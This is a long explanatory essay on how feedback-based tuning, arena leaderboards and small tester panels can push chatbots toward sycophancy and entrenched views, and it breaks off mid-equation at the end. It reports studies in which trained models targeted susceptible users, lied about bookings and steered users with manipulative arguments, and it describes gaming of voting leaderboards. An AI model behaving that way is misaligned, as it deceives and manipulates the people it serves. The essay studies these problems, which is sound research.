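This kind of targeting is easy to miss. If 2% of users are susceptible, a reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with that share of susceptible users scored about the same as the original.

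The researchers tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety data to the training did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. It also improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the therapy setting, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that passed. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by bringing up the weather.

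The simulated users reacted as the researchers had told them to, and the researchers call the setting about harmful choices unrealistic. Their study shows what this kind of training can produce when some users reward harmful answers, but it doesn't measure how many real users do. Nobody appears to have repeated it with real people, which would require giving them harmful advice.

### Training on heart reactions

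In the closest published test with real users, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly on the heart reactions users can leave on its messages. They built a reward model that predicts hearts and combined it with helpfulness and safety models based on expert annotators' judgments. Three versions differed only in the weight given to hearts. The team randomly assigned users to these versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

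| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The chatbot also said goodbye more often, because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation. With the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply. Users leave hearts on only about 0.1% of messages, so the 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. In return, the annotators would judge the chatbot noticeably less helpful.

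Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the simulated study. But they found that their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and sometimes marked down proper refusals. It predicted users' reactions very well, with a correlation of 0.95 between its average score and the change in heart reactions across ten other versions of the chatbot. They suggest using it, together with checks on accuracy and safety, to decide which versions to release.

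### Drift without any training on ratings

A company that never trains on a click can still move its model toward what users like, simply by releasing the version they prefer. This is best-of-N selection, with whole models in place of answers. If the versions' agreement rates and vote scores both follow bell curves, the expected change from picking the winner is

change in agreement = ρ · s · m(N)

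Here s is the standard deviation of the agreement rate across versions, and ρ is the correlation between a version's agreement rate and its score with users. The last term, m(N), is the expected highest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for ten versions and 2.0 for 27. If s is 5 percentage points and ρ is 0.5, picking the best of ten versions raises agreement by about 4 points. Repeating the selection adds to the gain, as it does in animal breeding. If the team builds ten new variants around each winner, with the same spread, six rounds raise agreement from 50% to about 73%.

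OpenAI also selected a model this way. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its engineers made many versions of the April update, narrowed them to a handful with intelligence and safety tests, and then tried those on users. OpenAI released the version known internally as HH, which stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Users' approval therefore shaped the update both in training and in the choice of version, and leaving the clicks out of training would have removed only the first influence.

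The best figures on selection come from Chatbot Arena, a voting site run by LMArena, which uses a Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many versions there privately and publish only the best result. In early 2025 they counted 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

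The researchers entered two identical copies of a model under different names to see what a company could gain from this. Purely by chance, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. A company that published only the higher score would climb the ranking, but its users would get the same model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Choosing between those versions does affect what users get, and it can move the model toward the voters' taste. A 38-point lead corresponds to winning only about 55% of votes, and part of it may also be chance because the margins of error overlap.

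The gain from testing many versions is less clear. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported about 100 points for ten versions in one part of their paper but about 50 points for twenty in another. They acknowledge that most of them worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the same ranking.

Llama 4 shows how far a version built for voters can differ from the one the public gets. Meta's launch announcement, quoted in Willison's *Llama 4* (2025), gave an LMArena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model, which was different from the downloadable version. In a statement that Willison reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's match-ups. The model's answers in them were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons,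 according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of versions, and according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the rules did not specifically forbid customised entries. LMArena then changed its policy. It is unclear whether the experimental version was one of the 27, or how much of its score came from tuning rather than selection. The published differences are in style, but Arena's voters also tend to prefer agreeable answers, so a company that picks versions by their votes could also end up with a model that agrees more with users.

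### Ordinary users and the five testers

Ordinary users have clear advantages over the five testers because they disagree with one another about cases like Dana's and bring problems that no small team would think of. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time of the April update. With that many people, opposing views largely cancel out, but the shared liking for being agreed with remains, so the main risk is sycophancy rather than preference capture.

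Users also judge quickly. Someone in Dana's position can click a thumbs-up seconds after reading the advice, long before finding out how it affects the friendship. Most users never click, and those who do may differ from the rest. The testers can reread an answer, compare it with another and argue about it. In April 2025 a small group of experts sensed a problem that the A/B test had missed. They were experienced designers who knew OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour and had spent considerable time with the new version. That made them good judges of whether the model had changed for the worse, but it would not entitle five people to decide for everyone what someone in Dana's position should do.

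Williams and colleagues point out that a model also has more information about live users than about paid annotators. It usually has none about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. Users reveal a good deal about themselves as they talk, and stored memories add more. Annotators who hold the conversations themselves are exposed in the same way, as are the five testers, who write the scenarios.

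## How the model changes the people who rate it

The earlier example of repeated rounds assumed that the testers' opinions stayed fixed while the model changed. Real testers read hundreds of the model's answers, and some may change their minds. Suppose one of the five starts out unsure whether Dana should report her friend, then reads a dozen well-argued answers in favor of reporting. In the next round, this tester marks "report" as the better answer more often. The reward model learns a stronger preference for reporting, and the next version of the model recommends it even more often. Because testers can move toward the model's views, agreement between the team and the model can rise even in a week when nobody retunes the model.

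A tester can also strengthen the reward by becoming more certain of the side they already favour. If a tester picks "report" in 70% of mixed pairs, the reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If they later pick it in 90%, the gap is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. At β = 3, tuning would multiply the odds of "report" by 729 instead of about 13.

### What agreeable advice does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how agreeable advice affects people's judgment of their own behaviour. Cheng also led the work on ELEPHANT. In two experiments, 1,605 participants in total imagined themselves in one of four Reddit disputes. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read a reply that either approved of the poster's behaviour or agreed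 with the community. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight exchanges. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after the agreeable advice than after the disapproving advice, on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own dispute |
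|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% apologised or admitted fault after disapproving advice, compared with 50% after agreeable advice. Telling participants that an AI had written the advice did not significantly weaken its effect.

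People also rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15% higher for quality. In the first and third experiments, they trusted the agreeable model 6 to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. A developer who tuned a model on such ratings would give higher rewards to the answers that made people surer of themselves.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The disapproving advice may have lowered people's confidence as much as the agreeable advice raised it, so the difference between the two groups doesn't show how much agreement alone affected people. The researchers measured opinions right after a single exchange, so it's unclear whether the change would last until a tester's next round.

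### Is the 49% gap relative or in percentage points?

Cheng and colleagues also compared 11 models with people who had answered the same requests for advice, mostly on Reddit. The Decoder reported that the models approved of users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, but the newsletter post *When the Robot is a Suck-Up*, from Elise Is Overthinking It, gave the gap as 49 percentage points.

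The 49% figure is in percentage points, although the paper's wording ("49% more often") suggests a relative increase. The caption to the paper's chart describes each model's figure as a difference from a human baseline of 39%. The preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues released in 2025 under the same title lists the underlying rates. The models endorsed the user's action in 77 to 94% of cases. Their average of about 87% is 48 points above the human rate, and more than twice as high. (The published paper gives 49% in its summary and 48% in its results.) A relative increase of 49% would have put the average at 58%.

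These rates count only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved. They exclude 57 to 86% of each model's replies and 68% of the human ones, which were classed as neutral or only implicitly approving. Across all replies in the preprint's table, the models explicitly approved about 25% of the time and people about 12%. The models explicitly disapproved about 3% of the time and people 19%. Much of the gap therefore comes from the models rarely telling people they were wrong.

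The models sided with the poster 51% of the time on 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The human figure is 0% because the researchers chose only posts with that verdict.

In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng (2026) accepts the main findings but questions the method and interpretation. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues concede that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, and expect different amounts of support from each. Their baseline was strangers on Reddit with no stake in the dispute. A person's friends might well be more supportive, and Cheng and colleagues leave open whether using friends as the baseline would narrow the gap between AI and human responses.

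### A test with a no-advice group

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, object that comparing agreeable advice with disapproving advice can't show the effect of using AI compared with not using it. In their own experiment, about 1,500 people each made ten decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger. Everyone first said which way they were leaning. One group then decided straight away without advice, while the others discussed the decision with a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding.

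The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it, but it still brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than no advice did. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push these people further apart. Users of a version instructed to be more sycophantic ended up about as far apart as people who got no advice. They also found it less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary chatbot. This is consistent with the preference for agreement that Cheng and colleagues found, since people may prefer support to disapproval without wanting more and more of it.

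The decisions were mostly economic, and none involved a participant's own quarrel, so the result doesn't rule out the effects that Cheng and colleagues measured. It suggests that a mildly sycophantic model can still influence what people decide. If the same holds for moral questions, two testers who disagree about Dana could come to agree by reading the same model's answers, and the ratings would contain less of the disagreement that keeps the reward gap small. That might be an improvement, because the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate on decisions with a correct answer. It also made them more confident in general.

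### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that when a whole population both trains a model and learns from it, the feedback loop can entrench beliefs, including false ones, until alternatives nearly disappear.

Their formal model has N members, one AI and N − 1 people, who all try to estimate an unknown quantity. Everyone keeps making new, imperfect observations. The AI also learns from each person's stated belief, giving it a weight of λ₁, and each person learns from the AI's belief with a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. People treat the AI's belief as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it, so they count some of their own evidence twice. The group locks in when

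(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which confidence grows each time it passes from the people to the AI and back. If it is above 1, the confidence they take from each other grows exponentially and outweighs the new observations, which add confidence only at a steady rate, so early chance errors become permanent. If it is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in, while with five testers the weights would have to exceed about 0.45.

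The theorem shows that a locked-in group will almost certainly miss the exact truth, but not by how much. It also assumes there is a quantity to observe, which is doubtful in Dana's case. Even in a case like Dana's, though, a group can become more certain without learning anything new.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 agents, all played by a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each agent held an opinion on a contested question, such as whether population decline is good for young people. In every round, another copy of the model summarised all the opinions, and the agents read this summary as the view of an authority and updated their opinions. On all four questions, the opinions clustered near one end of the scale. But the agents had instructions about how much to trust the authority, and a language model may defer to a summary more readily than a person would.

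*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) summarises a study in which AI-only groups lost more variety as they revised stories than mixed groups of people and AIs did. It also cites work showing that contact with AI can amplify people's small initial biases.

### Signs of lost variety in real conversations

For evidence from real use, Qiu and colleagues turned to WildChat, with about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 users and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They extracted the concepts in these conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main analysis covers concepts about morality, politics or religion in the users' own messages. It measures variety with a score they call lineage diversity:

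D = (log T − log E[T / T_uv]) / log T

T is the number of concepts in the tree. For two concepts u and v drawn at random from the messages, T_uv is the number of concepts in the smallest branch that contains both, and E is the average over such pairs. D ranges from 0 for identical concepts to 1 for completely unrelated ones. If the tree has a million concepts and every pair shares a branch of 1,000, D is 0.5.

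Over the year, the diversity of value-related concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The stronger evidence is that when the site switched to a newer version of a model, the trend in diversity turned downward on the main measure. This happened at all three switches the researchers could test. They reasoned that most other influences change gradually and so wouldn't bend the trend suddenly on those dates. Among the most active 1% of users, updates were also associated with lower diversity on all six measures. Only two of these results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

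Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't yet know why diversity dropped. Something else may have changed on the same dates, and OpenAI may not have trained the new versions on these conversations. The score also describes what people wrote about rather than what they believed, and people might bring a narrower range of moral topics to a chatbot because a new version handles some of them better. The researchers propose experiments that randomly vary what users see to establish the cause.

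A model that adapts to each user might preserve more variety. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulated 100 authors who shared a writing assistant. Updating the assistant on their writing made their styles converge faster and further, while giving each author more individual feedback left up to three times as much variety. With moral opinions, though, this adaptation could amount to sycophancy, since each user would hear their own view repeated.

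### Two equations for the loop

A small invented example shows what happens when the testers and the model both move. Let m be the model's position on a scale from 0 (always put loyalty first) to 100 (always put honesty first), and let h be the testers' average position. Each week the model moves a fraction a of the way toward the testers, and the testers move a fraction b of the way toward the model:

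m(next week) = m + a · (h − m)
h(next week) = h + b · (m − h)

Subtracting the first equation from the second shows that the gap h − m shrinks by a factor of 1 − a − b each week. As long as a + b is between 0 and 1, the two sides approach a common position without overshooting:

meeting point = (a · h₀ + b · m₀) / (a + b)

where h₀ and m₀ are the starting positions. If the testers start at 80, the model at 40, a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, they meet at (24 + 4) / 0.4 = 70. The faster the testers move relative to the model, the closer the meeting point is to the model's original position.

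| Model's speed, a | Testers' speed, b | Model after six weeks | Testers after six weeks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 78.1 | 80.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 68.6 | 70.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 49.5 | 51.4 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 1.9 |

The gap shrinks from 40 points to 1.9 in every row, because its size depends only on a + b. A team that tracks only its current agreement with the model would see the same progress in all four cases. In the last row, the model's view has not changed, and the testers have adopted it.

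Real speeds would vary between people and over time, and the equations leave out how certain people are of their opinions. They also assume that the model shows everyone the same position. A sycophantic model would repeat each tester's own opinion back to them, so testers might keep the same opinions and only become more certain of them.

### Telling the two movements apart

To measure drift, the team already needs records of the model's first answers and the testers' own views from before the feedback began. It can use the same records to find out how far the model and the testers each moved. After six weeks, the testers answer the same questions again without the model's help. In the second row of the table, the new model is 11.4 points from the testers' original views, down from 40, so the model has moved 28.6 points toward the testers. The original model is 30.5 points from the testers'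 new views, also down from 40, so the testers have moved 9.5 points toward the model.

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas on a scale from 0 to 10. After the first session, the team adjusted an AI system to match the ratings and used it to choose new ideas for the second. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first batch, but the score of a human-written idea included in both sessions also rose, by 0.44 points. After the team subtracted each person's change in rating for the repeated idea, no gain remained. Both estimates are uncertain, since the rise for the repeated idea was not statistically significant and the corrected result is compatible with a gain of up to about 0.45 points.

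The study also found individual ratings so inconsistent that only a change of more than 4.4 points between one person's two ratings of the same idea would be clear evidence of a real shift. If the five testers' ratings were as noisy as these and their errors were independent, the team would need about 20 re-ratings of unchanged answers, four from each tester, to detect an average shift of one point. Mixing these answers in with new ones would make testers less likely to recognise them and repeat their old marks.

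Re-interviewing testers shows that their views have changed, but not why. They may have persuaded one another or read something about whistleblowers. Comparing them with new testers from the same pool would help identify the cause. The team could recruit ten people, choose five at random to start now, and keep the other five away from the model until week six. Both groups would then answer the scenarios and rate the saved answers from the first and latest versions of the model, without knowing which version wrote which. If only the experienced group has moved toward the model's original position, taking part in the testing is the likely cause, though with five people in each group, the difference would have to be large to rule out chance.

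A good argument in the model's answers may have persuaded the experienced testers, so the fresh group's opinion isn't necessarily better. The team can ask the experienced testers what changed their minds and present those reasons, without naming the model, to people who have never used it. Once the fresh testers have worked through a round of answers, the next comparison needs new people.

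## Choosing whose feedback counts and how to combine it

Whether the model's drift toward the five testers' views is a fault depends on what their ratings were for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority because of whom they represent, which gives the developer a reason to follow their decision even when it thinks they are wrong.

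If the company uses testers to extend its own judgment, the tuning is meant to shift the model toward their views, as long as they judge as the company would. If it uses them as a source of evidence, the shift is an improvement only to the extent that they know something the company doesn't. Five colleagues who happened to be available have no claim to decide for everyone else, so the shift can't be justified by their authority.

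### What each role requires

Each role calls for different people and different questions, and disagreement means something different in each. The questions below adapt Coyne's examples to Dana's case.

| Role | Who should rate | What to ask | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who can predict the designers' view | Which answer best fits company policy? | Some raters have misread the designers |
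| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, would this advice harm Dana? | Some raters are mistaken |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or good judges of opinion | Would most people find this advice acceptable? | The community is divided |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the model be able to give this advice? | People need a fair way to decide |

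Suppose the team hands its work to a panel of ethicists. Their judgments could be evidence of what is right if moral questions have right answers and training in ethics helps people find them, but philosophers dispute both points. The panel would also have no more authority than the five testers, because the public did not choose the ethicists either.

A paid crowd suits extension because the company can instruct and filter its members. Coyne classes OpenAI's InstructGPT project as extension, partly because its researchers applied a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with the researchers' own labels when choosing applicants. The same filter would make a crowd unreliable as evidence of public opinion, because it removes people for disagreeing.

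A sample of the public could have authority, but Coyne adds that the company would probably have to consent. One objection is that the company still sets up the whole process and employs the raters. Coyne replies that a company could set up the process and then leave it alone, as governments do with independent agencies, but this reply works only if the company actually does so.

Coyne recommends splitting the ratings by subject and choosing a role for the ratings on each subject. In Dana's case, lawyers could check what the answer says about whistleblower protection, and the company could settle the tone. Whether honesty should come before loyalty is harder. Coyne thinks the evidence role doesn't fit when reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the question, which leaves extension or authority. Anyone who believes Dana's question has a right answer will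 reject this view, and Coyne acknowledges that the choice of role depends partly on metaethics. Splitting the ratings also leaves open how much each part should count in the final reward.

One clear advantage of extension is that the company stays responsible for what its model says. Coyne warns against claiming one role while practising another. A company that selects raters for agreeing with it, then announces that the public has decided, shifts the blame for bad advice onto people who never had any power. The five testers could reasonably say that their model gives the team's advice, but the same ratings would not justify saying that it is better at ethics or that it is what people want.

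### Collecting a wider range of views

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the British and American populations by age, gender and ethnicity. Participants described their backgrounds and values, then talked to 21 language models and rated the answers on a sliding scale. The researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects. Because each rating is linked to a participant's profile, other researchers can see who disagreed with whom.

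The team used these ratings to simulate what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people, let each group pick the model it rated highest, and checked how the wider population had rated that model. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited the population less well. In the American sample, groups of 100 men chose worse for the population than representative groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white people seemed to choose slightly better for the population as a whole, but worse for people who were not white.

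In the American sample, even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when they saw it beside up to three others. If there is no single model that most people prefer to all the alternatives, choosing raters better can't produce one.

Random selection doesn't make a team of five representative either. If the public splits 70–30 on Dana, five people drawn at random will include nobody from the smaller side about 17% of the time. A larger pool solves that problem, but its members would still like being agreed with. PRISM's participants also rated answers to their own prompts, an arrangement that Shapira and colleagues suspect encourages sycophancy.

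Recruiting varied raters helps little if the answers they choose between are all similar. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose among answers reflecting different values. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same everyday prompts. In English, the models leaned almost entirely toward secular values and self-expression over tradition and security. Only 41% of the participants' scores fell in the range the models covered. When a model wrote four answers independently, on average 15% of the sets included one that favoured traditional values.

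Asking one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values" raised that figure to 60%. To test whether this helped training, the researchers used GPT-4o in place of a human rater, told it to prefer one kind of value, and tuned Llama models on its choices. The tuned models were hardly more likely than the originals to express the chosen value when the answers were written independently, even by 21 different models. When the answers were deliberately varied, the tuned models beat the originals on that value in roughly 70 to 90% of comparisons. In Dana's case, a rater who thinks she should stay silent can't express that preference if every answer tells her to report.

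Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so the data preserve disagreement about the same question. Raters also explained 44% of their choices in writing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later compared three datasets and found the weakest preference for agreement in Community Alignment.

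The researchers supplied some of the opening prompts and the raters supplied others. The five testers could similarly divide the work, with some writing the scenarios and others rating the answers. A tester then couldn't hint at the desired answer in a scenario and reward the model for taking the hint. The writers would still decide which dilemmas the model trains on, so they too should come from more than one office.

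The team could also replace some testers every few rounds, before they have read so many of the model's answers that they start to think the same way. Rotation changes little if each newcomer is a friend of the person leaving. It also removes experienced testers, so a small permanent group might keep checking for changes in tone while new people judge the moral advice. If everyone writes down a choice and a reason before the group discusses a case, the team can check later whether people already agreed before the discussion.

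### Asking the public for rules

Developers can also ask people what rules a model should follow. In constitutional AI, a language model compares answers using written principles, and the developer uses those judgments for tuning. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, argues that the public can understand and debate such principles more easily than the choices of crowdworkers.

 

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test run in 2023 by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. The two organisations recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates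 and unusable entries.

The researchers did not simply keep the statements with the most votes. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, and each statement received a score:

group-aware consensus = share agreeing in group 1 × share agreeing in group 2

Suppose group 1 contains 80% of the participants. If 90% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 agree with a statement, it has 80% support overall but scores 0.36 (0.9 × 0.4). A statement with 70% support in both groups scores 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7) and ranks higher. The effective cut-off was 0.723, which a statement reaches with about 85% agreement in each group. This scoring protects the smaller group, but a rule on a divisive question like Dana's would almost certainly fail. The principles that passed were broader, such as being as unbiased and objective as possible, and the researchers left the model to resolve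 conflicts between them.

They then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two lists shared about half their ideas. The models did equally well in language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Neither model was more politically slanted than the other, though the public's model matched every political group's survey answers slightly less well, probably because it more often declined to give opinions. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* takes these results as a sign that more democratic tuning is possible. The results show that public input need not make a model worse, but the researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its principles.

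OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, and explained their choices. OpenAI compared these rankings with those of a model applying the Model Spec, its written rules for how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They disagreed with it most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

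OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes, then reviewed them internally. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary, OpenAI clarified its wording on political content for broad audiences, rejected a popular request for more individually tailored political content because of the risk of mass manipulation, and postponed allowing erotica for adults. These decisions may be sensible, but they show that participants advised the company and had no authority in Coyne's sense. OpenAI also acknowledges that it did not check the final proposals with the participants.

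In January 2026 the company released more of what the participants had said. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), people rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could write their own. The full version of the dataset has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, including some that contradict each other. For a prompt about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to leave out religious commentary unless the user wants it, and another is to include the relevant Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and the researchers warn that it often reflects the dominant views.

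To test the criteria, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. Criteria like these predict a crowd's average preference better than any one person's.

Averaging the ratings can also hide a conflict. If seven people rate "tell Dana to report" at +4 and three rate it at −8, the average is +0.4, which looks like near-indifference even though everyone has a strong opinion.

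### One disagreement, two possible winners

Suppose answer A tells Dana to report her friend, and answer B tells her to talk to the friend first. A is worth +1 to 70% of raters and −2 to the other 30%, and B is worth 0 to everyone.

| Way of combining the views | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise vote | 70% | 30% | A |
| Average value | 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = +0.1 | 0 | A, narrowly |
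| Value to the worst-off group | −2 | 0 | B |

Ordinary preference optimisation follows the majority vote here. At β = 3, a model that starts out evenly split between the answers would end up giving answer A 93% of the time. The result would be the same even if A were worth −20 to the minority, because raters mark which answer is better but not by how much.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when raters differ in ways the data do not record, standard preference learning ranks answers by a rule called the Borda count. If every pair of answers comes up equally often, the Borda count ranks each answer by the share of its comparisons that it wins. With more than two answers, the outcome can differ from a majority vote.

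Suppose the team adds answers C and D, which everyone values at −0.5 and −1. Answer A still wins 70% of its comparisons with each of the other answers. B wins 30% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C and D, for an average of 77%. B now gets the higher reward, although no rater has changed their mind. The people who choose the candidate answers can therefore change the result without rating anything.

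One response is to protect the group that does worst. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, estimates a separate reward for each group of raters and tunes the model to raise the lowest one. In the example, this method chooses B. It would still choose B if only 1% of raters disliked A, even though A's average value would then be +0.97. Someone must also decide what counts as a group, and whether one person's −2 means the same as another's.

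Other proposals make the developer's choice more visible. In jury learning, which Coyne discusses as an example of the authority role, the developer states which groups should decide a question and in what proportions. Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. The field offers no rule that is best for every purpose, but it shows which desirable properties each one lacks. Majority rule, for instance, is easier to defend when people who lose on one question can win on another than when the same 30% lose on every dilemma.

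A model can also represent several views instead of choosing one. It could explain the main views on Dana's problem, argue from whichever values a user asks for, or vary its answers in proportion to public opinion. The first two seem more useful to Dana than the third, which would leave her advice to chance. But presenting several views can make a weak position look respectable, and someone who has to decide by Monday may want a recommendation. A model that guesses which view a user would like and presents only that one is still being sycophantic.

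### Raters who try to influence the result

So far, we have assumed that raters report what they really think. Under the average rule, the 30% who dislike A could rate it −3 instead of −2, which would lower the average from +0.1 to −0.2 and make B win. The majority could then exaggerate in turn. On a scale with fixed ends, everyone who wants to win has a reason to give the highest or lowest possible score, so the average becomes little more than a vote count. A rule that protects the worst-off group gives people an even stronger reason to exaggerate their losses.

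A majority vote between two answers is safer because nobody can help their preferred answer by voting against it. This protection disappears with the four answers above. If the majority falsely ranks B below C and D, B's share of wins drops from 77% to 30%, and A comes first again. The reward model also learns to rank B below two answers that everyone considers worse.

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that this problem is general. Suppose a voting rule always selects one winner, any of three or more options can win, and people may rank them in any order. Then either one person's ranking always decides the result, or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. A developer who wants honest ratings therefore has to restrict the choices, limit the kinds of preference people can have, or accept some manipulation.

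A well-known exception applies when the options lie on a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Suppose the five testers say how firmly the model should urge Dana to report, from 0 to 100, and their honest answers are 20, 40, 60, 70 and 90. The average is 56. The first tester could lower it to 52 by answering 0, but the median would stay at 60. No tester can move the median closer to their favourite by lying.

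But the median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. In the 70–30 example, the median value of A is +1 however much the minority would lose. If A were worth −20 to them, its average value would be −5.3, but its median would still be higher than B's. Many moral disagreements also can't be placed along a single line, since people can differ about Dana's duties to her friend, her employer and the friend's sick parent all at once.

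Coordinated groups are a greater danger when raters volunteer. If users react to 1,000 of every million messages, a campaign that added 500 reactions would supply a third of the feedback from a tiny share of the conversations. Inviting raters at random and limiting each account's weight would make such campaigns harder. A developer can also look for accounts that rate in unison, but members of a real minority may rate alike too, and removing them would make the pool less representative.

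## Limiting drift during training and before release

Even a varied group of raters may like being agreed with, and any group can pass its opinions on to the model. Developers therefore need ways to limit drift during tuning and to catch it before release. They can lower the optimisation pressure, restart each round from a fixed version of the model and pool the data from all rounds, but lower pressure and restarts also limit improvement. Researchers have proposed more selective methods and tested them against sycophancy, but not against preference capture.

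### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting an amount λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a user whose view is false:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − λ · A(x, y)

As before, A is 1 for agreeing answers and 0 for all others. The aim is to choose λ so that tuning leaves the share of agreeing answers where it was. Tuning multiplies each answer's probability by e^(β · r), so the penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing answer by a further e^(−β · λ). If p is the share of agreeing answers before tuning, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and other answers, the share after tuning is

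p · m₁ · e^(−β · λ) / [p · m₁ · e^(−β · λ) + (1 − p) · m₀]

This equals p when m₁ · e^(−β · λ) = m₀. Taking logarithms gives

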